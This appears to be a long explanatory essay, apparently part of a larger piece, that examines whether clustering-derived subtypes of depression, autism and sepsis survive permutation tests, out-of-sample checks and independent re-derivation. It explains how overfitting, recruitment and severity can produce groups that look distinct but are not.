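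They started with 37,675 connectivity features and kept the 150 that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms. This preserved the original study's ratio of about eight features for every ten patients. CCA then gave canonical correlations of 0.99 and 0.97, higher than in the original study. The conventional significance test, which the original study had also used, gave a p-value below 0.0001.

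Dinga and colleagues then ran a permutation test. They shuffled the symptom scores among the patients, which breaks any real link between brain and symptoms, and repeated both the feature selection and the CCA on the shuffled data. They did this 1,999 times, and the shuffled data often produced canonical correlations as high as the real ones (p = 0.64 for the first and p = 0.99 for the second).

They also measured how well the correlations held in patients the procedure had not seen. They divided the sample into ten parts, selected features and fitted CCA on nine, and applied the resulting weights to the tenth. Averaged over the ten parts, the correlations fell from 0.99 and 0.97 to 0.07 and −0.07.

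The evidence for the clusters was also weak. The Calinski-Harabasz index and the silhouette were both highest for three groups, at 109 and 0.34. The team compared these values with those from data simulated from a single Gaussian distribution, much as SigClust does. The p-values were 0.45 for the Calinski-Harabasz index and 0.19 for the silhouette, so a single Gaussian could easily have produced values this high.

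Finally, Dinga and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 187 times, leaving out a different patient each time. Removing one patient was enough to greatly change the contributions of individual symptoms and features, and patients moved between clusters. The original study had also checked the stability of its clusters, but it resampled only the two final scores, so it could not detect instability in the selection of features or in the CCA.

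We would expect unstable clusters if there were no groups. The two canonical variates are uncorrelated by construction, and CCA normally scales them to have equal variance. If their joint distribution is Gaussian, they form a round cloud with no natural boundaries.

### How noise can produce a correlation of 0.99

Suppose brain connectivity and symptoms were unrelated. Among 187 people, the correlation between one feature and one symptom would typically differ from zero by about 0.07 by chance. With 37,675 features and 17 symptoms, there are about 640,000 such correlations, and the 150 strongest would all be about 0.26 or higher in absolute value. Tested on its own, each would have a p-value below 0.0003.

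CCA then adds these chance correlations together. When features are uncorrelated with each other, the share of a symptom's variance they jointly explain is the sum of their squared correlations with it. About 15 such features, each correlating 0.26 with anxiety, would therefore reproduce every patient's anxiety score exactly.

The correlation can be high even without selection. If the 150 features were random numbers, a regression on them would explain on average 150/186, or 81%, of the variance in any one symptom, a correlation of 0.90. CCA also chooses the weighting of the 17 symptoms that maximises the correlation, which raises it to nearly 0.99. Dinga and colleagues cite textbooks that recommend between 10 and 42 patients per variable, but the biotype procedure had only about 1.3.

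The conventional test corrects for this kind of overfitting by accounting for the number of variables, but it assumes that researchers chose those variables without looking at the symptoms. The 150 features most correlated with the symptoms, out of 37,675, will fit them better than 150 random features would, even if all of them are noise. The test wrongly counts this advantage as evidence of a real relationship. The permutation test avoids this error by comparing the best 150 features in the real data with the best 150 in shuffled data.

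Drysdale and colleagues reported a p-value below 0.00001 for their canonical correlations, but they calculated it without allowing for the feature selection, so we can't use it to judge whether the correlations were real. An interpretability researcher would have the same problem if they searched a dictionary of thousands of features for the few that best matched a label on 187 texts, then reported how well those features matched on the same texts. Some features would match quite well even if the labels were random.

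### What the original study still had in its favour

Dinga and colleagues say their study is not a direct replication. The original patients all had active depression that had resisted treatment. According to their questionnaire scores, 30% of the Dutch patients were not depressed at the time of the scan, and another 34% had only mild symptoms. The Dutch patients rated their own symptoms on a different questionnaire, from which the researchers picked the 17 items that best matched the Hamilton scale. Their scans came from four sites whose patients differed in average severity, so correcting for site may have removed some real effects of depression.

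A success under such different conditions would have been strong evidence for the biotypes, but a failure is harder to interpret. The original finding could be false, or it could hold only for patients like those in the original study. Dinga and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they left out the patients who had only an anxiety disorder, but that addresses just one of the differences between the studies. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online database, lists one failed replication of the biotype study. If the entry refers to the Dutch study, the label "failed" is too simple because it leaves out these differences.

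The 92 additional patients also support the original study. Dinga and colleagues accept that these patients' symptom profiles could not have matched those of the discovery sample if connectivity and symptoms were unrelated. The match supports a link between brain and symptoms, but it is weaker support for four groups, because assigning new patients to the four biotypes would also give similar profiles if patients varied continuously.

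The criticism of the method holds regardless of how the samples differed. Dinga and colleagues showed that the procedure can return near-perfect correlations and a "best" number of clusters even when there is nothing to find. They concluded that the original evidence neither made any number of biotypes more likely than none nor ruled biotypes out. They added that the two connectivity scores might be useful without dividing patients into groups.

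### The original group's answer

In *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression*, Grosenick, Shi and colleagues (2018) responded to an early version of the Dutch study. Several of them had co-written the original paper. Using data from the same 220 patients, they tested whether the canonical correlations held up in patients left out of the analysis, which they had not tested before. They selected features and fitted CCA on a random 90% of the patients, measured the first canonical correlation in the other 10%, and repeated this 1,000 times for each number of features.

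Ordinary CCA did overfit. With 20 features, the median correlation in the left-out patients was 0.56. It fell as the team added features, approaching 0.1 with 190 features, while the correlation in the training patients rose above 0.9. The original study used nearly 180 features, in the range where ordinary CCA generalises badly.

The feature selection was also unstable. Many features correlated about equally well with the symptoms, so small changes in the sample altered which ones ranked highest. When the team selected 20 features, only three were chosen in more than 80% of the training samples.

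Grosenick and colleagues then tried regularised CCA, which adds a constant λ to the diagonals of the two matrices that CCA inverts, one for the connectivity features and one for the symptoms. This discourages large weights, so the method is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. With 160 features and the best values of λ, the median correlation in left-out patients rose to 0.74.

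That figure is probably a little too high. The team tried more than 1,000 combinations of settings and reported the one that did best in the left-out patients, so those patients were no longer entirely independent of the analysis. Grosenick and colleagues acknowledge that estimating prediction properly would require another set of patients. Still, ordinary CCA with 20 features gave a correlation of 0.56, far from the zero that Dinga and colleagues found. That result is hard to explain if connectivity and symptoms were unrelated in these patients.

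To find out why the Dutch result was so different, the team assembled 184 patients who resembled the Dutch sample, with mixed diagnoses and scans from four scanners. In the original 220 patients, 14 of 16 symptoms had more correlations with connectivity than expected by chance. In the mixed sample, 10 did, and the effects were uniformly small. This is evidence that differences between the samples, or in how the two teams processed the scans, explain part of the disagreement. The team also objected that the Dutch researchers had not corrected for differences between scanners, but the published version of the Dutch study describes such a correction.

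The two groups therefore agree that the original CCA overfitted. They disagree about whether the data also contained a real relationship, and Grosenick and colleagues have the better evidence for the original patients. But their reanalysis did not compare the four clusters with data without clusters. They still described the four-cluster solution as stable and clinically useful, though they suggested that rating patients along several dimensions might be better.

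### Two subtypes, or three, or six

Other researchers have found different numbers of subtypes in resting-state scans. Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach*, found three among 67 patients. A study of 1,148 patients, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, found two. According to *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes* (2024), a review, studies also disagree about how the subtypes relate to symptoms. These studies used different features and algorithms, so they need not all be wrong, but they do not confirm the original four.

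*Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (2026) describes an algorithm that chooses the number of subtypes itself. It found three in each of two datasets. This is closer to re-deriving subtypes than anything in the original biotype study, which always sorted new patients into the existing groups.

Clusters can also be stable without visible gaps between them. Hannon, Easley and colleagues (2022), in *Parsing clinical and neurobiological sources of heterogeneity in depression*, used data from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They formed six groups of people with depression, each with one prominent clinical feature such as low mood or late onset, and clustered each group on 90 measures from brain scans. The best solution was usually two clusters, and in five of the six groups the clusters were fairly stable, with an adjusted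 Rand index (ARI) above 0.6. Yet the clusters seemed relatively continuous when the researchers looked at them. Splitting a single elongated cloud of data points across its long axis would produce much the same picture.

The largest attempt to meet the Dutch criticisms is by Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*. They studied 801 patients with depression or anxiety, 95% of whom were not taking medication. They used 41 measures of six brain circuits that earlier research had linked to depression and anxiety, instead of searching tens of thousands of features for those that matched the symptoms. They took some measures at rest and others during tasks, such as looking at emotional faces or holding back a response. Because they did not use the patients' symptoms to choose or combine the measures,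 any symptom differences between the clusters would be independent evidence.

Hierarchical clustering gave six biotypes. Tozzi and colleagues applied the tests that Dinga and colleagues had proposed, and the silhouette was higher than a single Gaussian would usually produce (p = 0.016). When they clustered the same patients by whole-brain connectivity, as the original biotype study had, the silhouette was no higher than a single Gaussian would usually produce. The same was true for two other published sets of resting-state features and for their own measures without the task data.

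This is better evidence than the original study offered, but it isn't strong evidence of six separate groups. The average silhouette was only 0.065, so the typical patient was barely closer to members of their own biotype than to those of the nearest other one. With 801 patients, even a modest departure from a Gaussian can be statistically significant, whether or not there are clusters. Every solution with five or more clusters passed the same test. The team chose six partly because that solution contained a group their theory had predicted. Two of the six biotypes had only 15 and 44 patients.

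The groups were also only moderately stable. Leaving out one patient at a time gave an ARI of 0.80, but leaving out 20% of the patients reduced it to 0.35. Tozzi and colleagues call this good stability, although 0.35 is closer to chance than to perfect agreement. They also clustered half of the patients, assigned the other half to the resulting groups, and found similar patterns of brain activity in both halves. This is weak evidence that the groups are separate, because the second half was again assigned to existing groups rather than clustered independently.

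Some differences in symptoms and behaviour did hold up. The 258 patients in the largest biotype had unusually high activity in a circuit for cognitive control. They also had more anxiety symptoms and missed more targets in a test of sustained attention. The differences in anxiety and attention reappeared when the team split the sample at random and when they held out one of the four studies that had supplied the patients. Most of the other differences were small and did not reappear in these checks.

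The results for treatment are more tentative. In two trials, 250 of the patients received an antidepressant, a behavioural therapy or usual care. The biotype with high cognitive-control activity did better than the others on the antidepressant venlafaxine (p = 0.034), and another did better with the behavioural therapy (p = 0.037). The team counted any p-value below 0.05 as significant, and with so many combinations of biotype and treatment, a few would be that low by chance. Most of the groups they compared had fewer than ten patients, too few to repeat the analysis in separate halves of the sample. Tozzi and colleagues advise caution until someone tests the predictions in new patients.

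## Why have autism subtypes multiplied without settling?

Autistic people differ widely in how they communicate, how much support they need and what other conditions they have. The main American diagnostic manual divided autism into subtypes such as Asperger syndrome until 2013, when its fifth edition dropped them. According to *Validating autism subtypes*, a Transmitter article by two autism researchers, this was partly because there was no clear clinical distinction between the subtypes.

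Other researchers have looked for better subtypes by clustering. *Validation strategies for subtypes in psychiatry* (Agelink van Rentergem, Deserno and Geurts, 2021) reviewed 156 such studies published between 2001 and June 2020, with samples of 17 to 20,658 people. Of these, 82% found two to four subtypes. But almost every study used its own set of measures, such as language tests, facial features or markers of inflammation, so two studies that each found three subtypes may have found entirely different ones.

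For depression, at least one team reran an earlier study's procedure on new patients. Few autism researchers have done anything similar, so the review mostly documents missing tests and provides little evidence about how many of the subtypes would have failed such tests.

### Seven tests and how often researchers ran them

The review distinguishes seven kinds of validation and turns them into the Subtyping Validation Checklist (SUVAC), which ends with a question about preregistration.

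| Item | What the researchers do | Share of the 156 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-method replication | Group the same people with more than one method | 13% |
| Subtype separation | Report how distinct the groups are, or how certain each person's assignment is | 38% |
| Independent replication | Repeat the analysis on different people | 9% |
| Temporal stability | Repeat it on the same people at a later date | 3% |
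| External validation | Compare the groups on variables left out of the analysis | 88% |
| Parallel validation | Repeat the analysis with other measures of the same traits | 6% |
| Predictive validation | Compare the groups on left-out variables measured later | 3% |
| Preregistration | State the predictions before the analysis | Not counted |

Most studies used only one or two of the seven tests, and none used them all. The reviewers recorded whether researchers tried each test, not whether the subtypes passed it, so the 9% may include failed replications.

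External validation was by far the most common type of validation, but it was often uninformative. Researchers compared the groups most often on age, and often on sex. A difference in age may only mean that a study recruited older and younger participants differently. Agelink van Rentergem and colleagues recommend comparing groups on variables that correlate moderately with the ones used for clustering, because a variable with no correlation is probably irrelevant and one with a very high correlation tests almost nothing new.

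Few articles specified what result would count against their subtypes, which is why the checklist includes an item on preregistration. Kong and colleagues (2013) grouped people by gene expression, and the two groups corresponded to autistic children and their unaffected siblings. Verté and colleagues (2006) grouped autistic children by their communication skills, and the three groups did not correspond to the official diagnoses. The reviewers point out that researchers have treated a match like the first as support for the subtypes and a mismatch like the second as evidence against the diagnoses. If either result can count in the subtypes' favour, the comparison doesn't test them unless the researchers commit to a prediction beforehand.

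The reviewers value independent replication most, because it can provide strong evidence for or against a subtype. Cohen and colleagues (2017) clustered the sleep patterns of autistic young people separately at two schools and found stable and unstable sleepers at both. They followed this re-derivation with a re-assignment, sorting the participants at each school into the groups found at the other. Most samples are too small to divide like this. The median study had 190 participants, and about a third had fewer than 100.

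The interpretation of a temporal stability test depends on the interval between measurements. If people change groups within a few weeks, the groups are probably too unstable to be useful, but changes over ten years may simply be due to development. Georgiades and colleagues (2014) found three groups of children at diagnosis but only two when they repeated the analysis at age six, and the new groups did not correspond one-to-one with the old ones.

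Parallel validation shows whether the groups depend on a particular questionnaire or rater. Ozonoff and colleagues (2018) studied when children's symptoms first appeared and found a different number of groups in parents' ratings than in an examiner's. The reviewers also suggest splitting a long questionnaire at random and clustering on each half, which they had not seen anyone do. Predictive validation was equally neglected, although prognosis is one of the main reasons to want subtypes. Two of the few examples used groups formed at age two to predict diagnoses at age four.

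The two analytical tests are the weakest. Studies usually tested cross-method replication with closely related methods, such as k-means and hierarchical clustering, which can both split continuous data in the same place. Measures of separation, such as the silhouette and the Calinski-Harabasz index, can be high even when the data contain no groups.

### Different groups from the same interview

Differences in the input variables can't explain all the disagreement. Seven studies in the review grouped autistic children by their scores on the same diagnostic interview with parents, the ADI-R, and found from two to five subtypes. The seven include Bureau and colleagues (2008), Hu and Steinberg (2009), and Cholemkery and colleagues (2016).

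| Study | Participants | Interview scores used | Method | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau and colleagues | 1,484 | 4 | Latent class analysis | 5 |
| Hu and Steinberg | 1,954 | 123 | Hierarchical clustering and k-means | 4 |
| Cholemkery and colleagues | 463 | 4 | Hierarchical clustering | 3 |

The subtypes also differ in kind. Cholemkery and colleagues found groups that differed mainly in severity, whereas at least one of Hu and Steinberg's four groups had a different pattern of symptoms. The reviewers could not explain why the number of subtypes varied by looking at the method, the number of variables or the year of publication. They caution that the studies do not refute each other, since each may have sampled a slightly different population.

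But the number of groups can vary even when the participants stay the same. Kamp-Becker and colleagues (2010) ran five analyses on 140 people, about three-quarters of them autistic. They found either one or three groups from the parent interview, depending on the scores they used, and either two or three from a standard observation of behaviour. Cognitive tests gave two groups, one of which contained 99% of the people.

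Choosing a method also means deciding what makes two people similar. Suppose three children take the same three tests. Anna scores 90, 80 and 70, Ben scores 140, 130 and 120, and Carla scores 70, 80 and 90. A method based on distance would group Anna with Carla, because the distance between their scores is 28 points, compared with 87 for Anna and Ben. A method based on correlation would group Anna with Ben, because their scores rise and fall together (a correlation of 1), while Anna's and Carla's move in opposite directions (−1). Neither method is wrong, but they answer different questions, and *Clinical subtyping using community detection* (Agelink van Rentergem, Bathelt and Geurts, 2022) says that researchers rarely consider which one they are asking.

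They also tested how well several methods recover a known number of groups. They simulated samples of 100 to 400 people drawn from one to five groups, with 7 or 15 measures per person, similar to a typical autism study. In the largest samples, when the groups differed in their average scores, latent profile analysis (the version of latent class analysis for continuous measures) recovered three to five groups fairly well. But when there were only one or two groups, it reported far too many. Two of the three newer methods that work on correlations also failed to recognise when there was only one group. Of the 156 studies, 36% used latent class or latent profile analysis, so some of their subtypes could have come from samples with no groups in them.

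Recruitment can also make a continuous trait look like separate groups. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (*Categories or dimensions?*, 2026) simulated a single trait that varies continuously in the population, with three noisy measures of it. They combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 diagnosed people, all from the top 1% of the trait. Taxometric tests, which give a score from 0 (continuum) to 1 (category), produced a median of 0.88, and a clustering method consistently selected two groups over one. When all 2,000 people came from the general population, the median score was 0.47, which is inconclusive, and the clustering method selected one group.

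Real studies show the same pattern. Toffalini and colleagues reviewed 85 taxometric analyses of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and language impairment. Of the 31 that had probably combined participants in this way, 20 found categories, compared with 8 of the other 54. Most of these analyses tested whether a whole diagnosis is a category, but the problem can also affect subtypes. *Identifying Unique Subgroups of Emotional and Behavioral Presentations* (2026) reports four subgroups in a combined sample of autistic psychiatric inpatients and autistic young people living in the community. One subgroup had severe problems of every kind. Inpatients are likely to have more severe problems, so combining the two sources could help produce such a group.

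### Groups that only rank people

Many autism subtypes mainly order people from mildly to severely affected. Beglinger and Smith (2001) found this in most of the 17 studies they reviewed, and it remains common. *Heterogeneity of Response to Early Start Denver Model* (2026) describes three groups of young children in an early intervention programme. At the start, one group had higher developmental scores, better everyday skills and fewer autistic features, and another was worse on all three. The third group is more interesting, because its children started with a significant delay but made large gains.

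Clustering tends to produce ranked groups when the measures correlate. Suppose researchers measure eight traits, the median number in the 2021 review, in people whose scores follow a single Gaussian distribution, and every pair of traits correlates 0.5. The data then spread three times as far in the direction of overall severity as in any direction perpendicular to it. K-means with three clusters divides a large sample along the severity direction into a mild group (27% of people), a middle group (46%) and a severe group (27%). Each group averages about 0.9 standard deviations higher on every trait than the group below it.

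These groups would pass the most common test in the review. If quality of life has a correlation of −0.4 with overall severity, the mild and severe groups will differ by about one standard deviation in quality of life. In a study of 190 people, that difference would be highly significant, even though there are no subtypes.

Latent class analysis has a similar weakness. Its standard form assumes that traits are unrelated within each group, so it can account for correlations between traits only by adding groups. If the correlations come from a single continuum, the extra groups represent different levels of that continuum.

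A single severity score would give the same information as these groups without implying a boundary between them. Toffalini and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should accept a subtype only if it predicts later outcomes or treatment response better than severity and other known factors do.

### Two groups that came back in new participants

Radhoe, Agelink van Rentergem and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Similarities in Differences Between Autistic Adults*, ran several of the missing tests. They preregistered their analysis plan and repeated the whole discovery procedure on new people. Their first sample included 114 autistic adults and the second 261, most of whom were diagnosed in adulthood. None had an intellectual disability. The researchers used 14 measures, including autistic traits, worry, emotional support, physical activity and mastery (the feeling of being in control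 of one's life). They calculated the correlation between each pair of people's scores, then used a community detection algorithm to look for groups with similar patterns.

The first sample gave groups of 49, 48 and 17 people. The largest had a strong sense of mastery and more positive emotions, the next had little sense of mastery and many worries, and the smallest was physically very active. The second sample gave groups of 124, 130 and 7. The two large groups had much the same profiles as before, but the group of seven did not resemble the active group. Radhoe and colleagues concluded that the third group was an artefact of the method, though they might have reported it as a subtype without the second sample.

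In both samples, the low-mastery group also had more cognitive difficulties, more psychological symptoms and a lower quality of life. The clustering used none of these measures, though some overlap with the ones it did use. For example, people who report a lot of negative emotion are likely to report symptoms of depression too.

This is a successful re-derivation, and much better evidence than most autism subtypes have, but it doesn't show that there is a boundary between the two groups. Radhoe and colleagues argue that the groups differ in kind rather than severity, because correlations compare people's patterns of high and low scores and ignore their overall level. However, a continuum can also produce opposite patterns if it affects some measures more than others. For example, three people could be average on education and life events, but on mastery and mood one could be a full standard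 deviation above average, one a tenth above, and one a tenth below. The first two people's patterns would have a correlation of 1, and the last two people's patterns a correlation of −1. The method would therefore separate the last two people, though they are nearly identical and near the middle of the continuum. The actual results look rather like this, since the groups differed most on mastery and mood and hardly at all on education or life events.

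Radhoe and colleagues also report that autistic and non-autistic adults formed separate groups in both samples. This is less surprising, because they recruited the non-autistic adults separately and excluded any with many autistic traits, symptoms of ADHD or close autistic relatives. Such exclusions can create a gap between groups even when traits vary continuously. The team has not yet reported whether people stay in the same group over time, but it has collected follow-up data to find out.

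### Four classes and their genes

Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs*, had a much larger sample and genetic data. They studied 5,392 autistic children aged 4 to 18 from SPARK, an American research cohort, using 239 features from questionnaires about behaviour and early development. They fitted a mixture model, which assumes that each child belongs to one of several classes, each with its own typical answers. The probability that a child with answers x belongs to class k is

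P(k | x) = π_k p_k(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(x)

where π_k is the share of children in class k and p_k(x) is how likely a child in that class would be to give those answers. The team tried up to 12 classes. No single statistic clearly pointed to the best number, so they chose four by combining several measures of fit with the opinions of clinicians about which solution made most sense.

| Class | Children | Compared with the other autistic children | Main genetic findings |
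|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate challenges | 1,860 (34%) | Fewer difficulties in all seven categories | Damaging new mutations in genes that tolerate damage somewhat better |
| Social/behavioral | 1,976 (37%) | More social, attention and mood difficulties, but no developmental delay | More common variants linked to ADHD and depression |
| Mixed ASD with DD | 1,002 (19%) | More developmental delay, but less ADHD, anxiety and depression | More rare, damaging inherited variants |
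| Broadly affected | 554 (10%) | More difficulties in all seven categories | The most damaging new mutations |

The first and last classes could be the two ends of a severity scale. The middle two can't be ranked by severity, because each has more difficulties than the other in some respects. One continuum of severity therefore can't explain all four classes, though two or more continua could.

The team also tested the classes in the Simons Simplex Collection, a separate cohort assessed by clinicians. They trained a new model on the 108 features the two cohorts shared and used it to sort 861 children from the second cohort. The class profiles in the two cohorts had a correlation of 0.93. The team then shuffled the data in two ways, thousands of times in all, and never got a correlation that high.

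This is a re-assignment, so the profiles could match even if there were no classes. The shuffled data don't rule this out, because they contain neither classes nor continua. Litman and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on the second cohort and report that it showed similar patterns. That is the more important test, but the 0.93 correlation comes from the re-assignment.

The genetic results are the most impressive part of the study, because the classes were formed without genetic data. Damaging new mutations, which neither parent carries, were 1.66 times as common in the Broadly affected class as in non-autistic siblings, compared with 1.17 times in the Social/behavioral class. The timing of gene activity also fits the classes' patterns of development. In the class with developmental delays, the mutations tended to affect genes most active before and shortly after birth. In the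 Social/behavioral class, whose early development was close to normal and whose diagnoses came later, they tended to affect genes that become more active after birth.

Some of these comparisons use small samples. Only 145 children in the Broadly affected class had the necessary data on mutations, and the team counted a result as significant at a false discovery rate of up to 10%. Researchers already knew that some of these genetic patterns go with intellectual disability. Dividing a continuum of developmental delay into groups would also produce average genetic differences between them. A stronger test would check whether the four classes predict children's mutations better than continuous scores for delay, attention and mood do.

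Outside researchers have been mostly positive. In The Transmitter's *Four autism subtypes map onto distinct genes, traits*, the neuroscientist Michael Lombardo says that the study supports the idea of "many autisms". But he notes that preschoolers and teenagers are at very different stages of development, and that his own studies of narrower age ranges have found fewer subtypes. (The Simons Foundation funds both The Transmitter and the SPARK data.) Thomas Bourgeron, a geneticist at the Institut Pasteur, wants to know more about how these children's lives develop over time. Scientific American points out that children within each class still vary a lot.

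*Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* (2026) already cites the four classes as evidence that the autism diagnosis combines conditions that probably have no common cause in the brain. It also describes the Social/behavioral class as especially common among people diagnosed in adolescence or adulthood, although nobody in the original sample was older than 18. The genetic differences between the classes make separate causes a reasonable hypothesis, but they are differences between group averages, and all four classes had more damaging new mutations than the non-autistic siblings.

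## Did the four sepsis phenotypes hold up in other hospitals?

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. For decades, researchers tested drugs against this response in broad groups of patients, and most trials showed no benefit. Martin-Loeches and Zhang (2026) write in *Precision medicine in sepsis* that one likely reason is how much patients with the same diagnosis differ. Some drugs may also have been given too late or acted on the wrong target. If sepsis has subtypes, a drug that fails on average could still help patients with one of them.

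The Sepsis Endotyping in Emergency Care (SENECA) project proposed four sepsis subtypes, called phenotypes. Another team has rerun SENECA's discovery procedure on more than 48,000 cases from three other countries, whereas few researchers have re-derived an autism subtype in new people.

### Four phenotypes from routine records

Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, studied 20,189 patients who met the criteria for sepsis within six hours of arriving at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2010 and 2012. They chose 29 routine variables, such as age, blood pressure, kidney function and lactate, and took the most abnormal value of each from those six hours. Many values were missing, so they used imputation, which estimates them from the patients' other measurements. They then clustered the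 patients using consensus clustering with k-means, and chose four groups based on the groups' sizes, how clearly the blocks separated in the heatmap and how consistently patients stayed together.

| Phenotype | Share of patients | Typical features | Died in hospital | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 33% | Fewest abnormal test results | 2% | 5% |
| β | 27% | Older, more chronic illness, kidney problems | 5% | 13% |
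| γ | 27% | More inflammation, lung problems | 15% | 24% |
| δ | 13% | Liver problems, low blood pressure, high lactate | 32% | 40% |

Latent class analysis also favoured four groups with similar features. But both methods can find groups in continuous data, so their agreement doesn't show that there are boundaries between the phenotypes.

Seymour and colleagues repeated the clustering on 43,086 later patients from the same 12 hospitals and reported a similar number of groups, with similar sizes and profiles. For a pneumonia study and three sepsis trials, they only assigned each patient to the nearest of the four original cluster centres. All four phenotypes appeared there too, but this method would be expected to produce that result whether or not the groups are real.

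Mortality differences between the phenotypes had already changed among later patients from the same hospitals, which was a reason for caution. In these patients, 28-day mortality was 9% for α, 11% for β, 9% for γ and 29% for δ, so only δ stood out. Patients with γ died about as often as those with α, whereas in the first cohort they had died nearly five times as often.

The phenotypes also differed in blood proteins that the clustering had not used. The median level of interleukin-6, which rises with inflammation, was three to eight times as high in δ as in α across four studies. This is external validation, although any grouping that separates sicker patients from less sick ones would tend to show a difference in inflammation.

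### Trials with a different mix of patients

Seymour and colleagues wanted to know whether the phenotypes could explain why sepsis trials disagree. They simulated new trials by drawing patients at random, with replacement, from three real trials, and varied the proportion of each phenotype. They ran 10,000 simulations for each mix.

ProCESS, one of the real trials, compared early goal-directed therapy, a multi-component resuscitation protocol, with other approaches. With the original mix of patients, 85% of the simulated trials found no difference, 15% found harm and none found a benefit. The share that found a benefit rose to 35% when most patients were α, and more than 60% found harm when half were δ. In simulations of a trial of activated protein C, 82% found a benefit with the original mix, but half found no difference when most patients were α.

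The simulations show how much the mix of phenotypes could matter if the phenotypes respond differently to treatment, but they are not evidence that the phenotypes do. Each simulated trial contains only copies of the original patients, so if δ patients happened to do badly on early goal-directed therapy in ProCESS, simulated trials with more δ patients will tend to repeat that chance result. In the real data, the phenotypes' responses to treatment differed significantly in ProCESS but not in the other two trials, and the team did not correct for multiple comparisons. However, changing the mix of phenotypes altered the ProCESS results more than changing the mix of severity levels did, which counts in the phenotypes' favour.

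### The same procedure in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo

In *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026) applied SENECA's selection criteria to hospital records from Sweden, England and Norway and found 48,246 cases. They used SENECA's 29 variables where possible (26 in Oslo), the same kind of imputation and the same clustering method, and fixed the number of groups at four.

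At each site, the researchers clustered the patients from scratch and also assigned each patient to the nearest SENECA cluster centre. They then matched each new cluster to the phenotype it most resembled and compared the two sets of labels.

| Site | Cases | Cohen's kappa | Adjusted Rand index (ARI) | Mortality, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 30,865 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 5% to 33% |
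| Oxford | 15,575 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 7% to 21% |
| Oslo | 1,806 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 10% to 44% |

With four equally large groups, these kappas would mean that about half the patients kept the same label, compared with a quarter by chance.

Yoon and colleagues also sorted Stockholm's patients four times, using the cluster centres from Stockholm, Oxford, Oslo and SENECA in turn. All four sortings gave the same label to 41% of the patients. Four unrelated divisions into equal groups would do so for fewer than 2%, so the four sets of centres have something in common. But if doctors chose treatments by phenotype, most patients' labels would depend on which set of centres the doctors used.

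Some phenotypes replicated better than others. All three sites produced an older group with kidney problems, much like β. Stockholm and Oxford each had a group with liver problems and high lactate, which resembles δ, but Oslo's closest match to δ was a group of younger patients with reduced consciousness. No site had a clear match for γ, whose features, such as fever and low albumin, were spread over several groups. Instead, Stockholm and Oxford had a younger group with low blood counts, and Oslo had a younger group with liver problems and slower blood clotting. Stockholm's cluster centres also agreed much better with Oxford's (an ARI of 0.57 on Stockholm's patients) than with SENECA's (0.30).

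It seems paradoxical to Yoon and colleagues that SENECA's external checks succeeded, since the patients in those checks arguably resembled the original cohort less than the patients in Yoon's cohort did. But SENECA's checks only re-assigned patients to existing cluster centres, which is a much easier test to pass.

### Why mortality differed anyway

Mortality still differed at least threefold between the groups at each European site. The paper describes these groups both as SENECA's phenotypes and as the sites' own, so it isn't clear which grouping the rates belong to. Yoon and colleagues say that mortality differences like these are to be expected from any method that divides patients using many measurements.

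Suppose that half of 1,000 patients have poor kidney function and half have high lactate, and that the two are unrelated. The risk of death is 4% for patients with neither problem, 12% for those with one and 28% for those with both. One hospital divides the patients by kidney function, and another divides the same patients by lactate. Both find mortality of 8% in one group and 20% in the other, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a million studies. Yet the two divisions agree no more than they would by chance, with an ARI of about 0.

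Any grouping will predict death if some of its groups contain sicker patients, so we can't use a link with mortality to judge which of these divisions is right, or whether either corresponds to a type of sepsis. SENECA's 29 variables include many measures of organ damage, so we should expect clustering on them to separate sicker from healthier patients. When Seymour and colleagues divided trial patients into quarters by APACHE III, a standard severity score, mortality varied about as much as it did across the four phenotypes.

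They argue that the phenotypes are more than severity levels, because β and γ had similar average organ failure scores but different patterns of abnormal results. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on those patterns, which the European sites only partly reproduced.

Radke, Bogatsch and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes*, assigned 1,089 intensive-care patients from a German trial to SENECA's phenotypes. The four groups were about equally ill, with a median organ-failure score of 9 or 10 in each. Mortality at 28 days ranged from 20% to 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and at 90 days it was between 37% and 40%. Only 93 of the patients were α or β, and nine of the variables were unavailable, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it is what one would expect if the original differences in mortality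 came mostly from severity.

The same problem can arise with a sparse autoencoder. A dictionary feature that fires more on difficult questions will help predict a language model's mistakes, but so will many other features that track difficulty.

### Could something else explain the disagreement?

The low agreement might reflect the data and methods rather than the phenotypes, and missing data are the most serious concern. In SENECA, 21 of the 29 variables were missing for more than a fifth of patients, and 12 were missing for more than half. In Stockholm, 13 variables were missing for more than a fifth of patients, and in Oxford, 8 were.

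SENECA's missing values were also far from random. The average recorded score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, was 11.4 across the cohort, 10.5 for δ, and between 12.8 and 13.6 for the other phenotypes. The overall average could be that low only if more than half of the recorded scores came from δ patients, who made up 13% of the cohort. Staff probably recorded the score mainly for people who looked very ill, so the clustering relied on estimated scores for many of the others.

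Seymour and colleagues got similar phenotypes when they left out the variables with the most missing data, which suggests that imputation did not create the groups. Oslo, which had the most complete records, agreed with SENECA no better than Oxford did. But Oslo also had the fewest patients and lacked three variables altogether, so this comparison is weak evidence.

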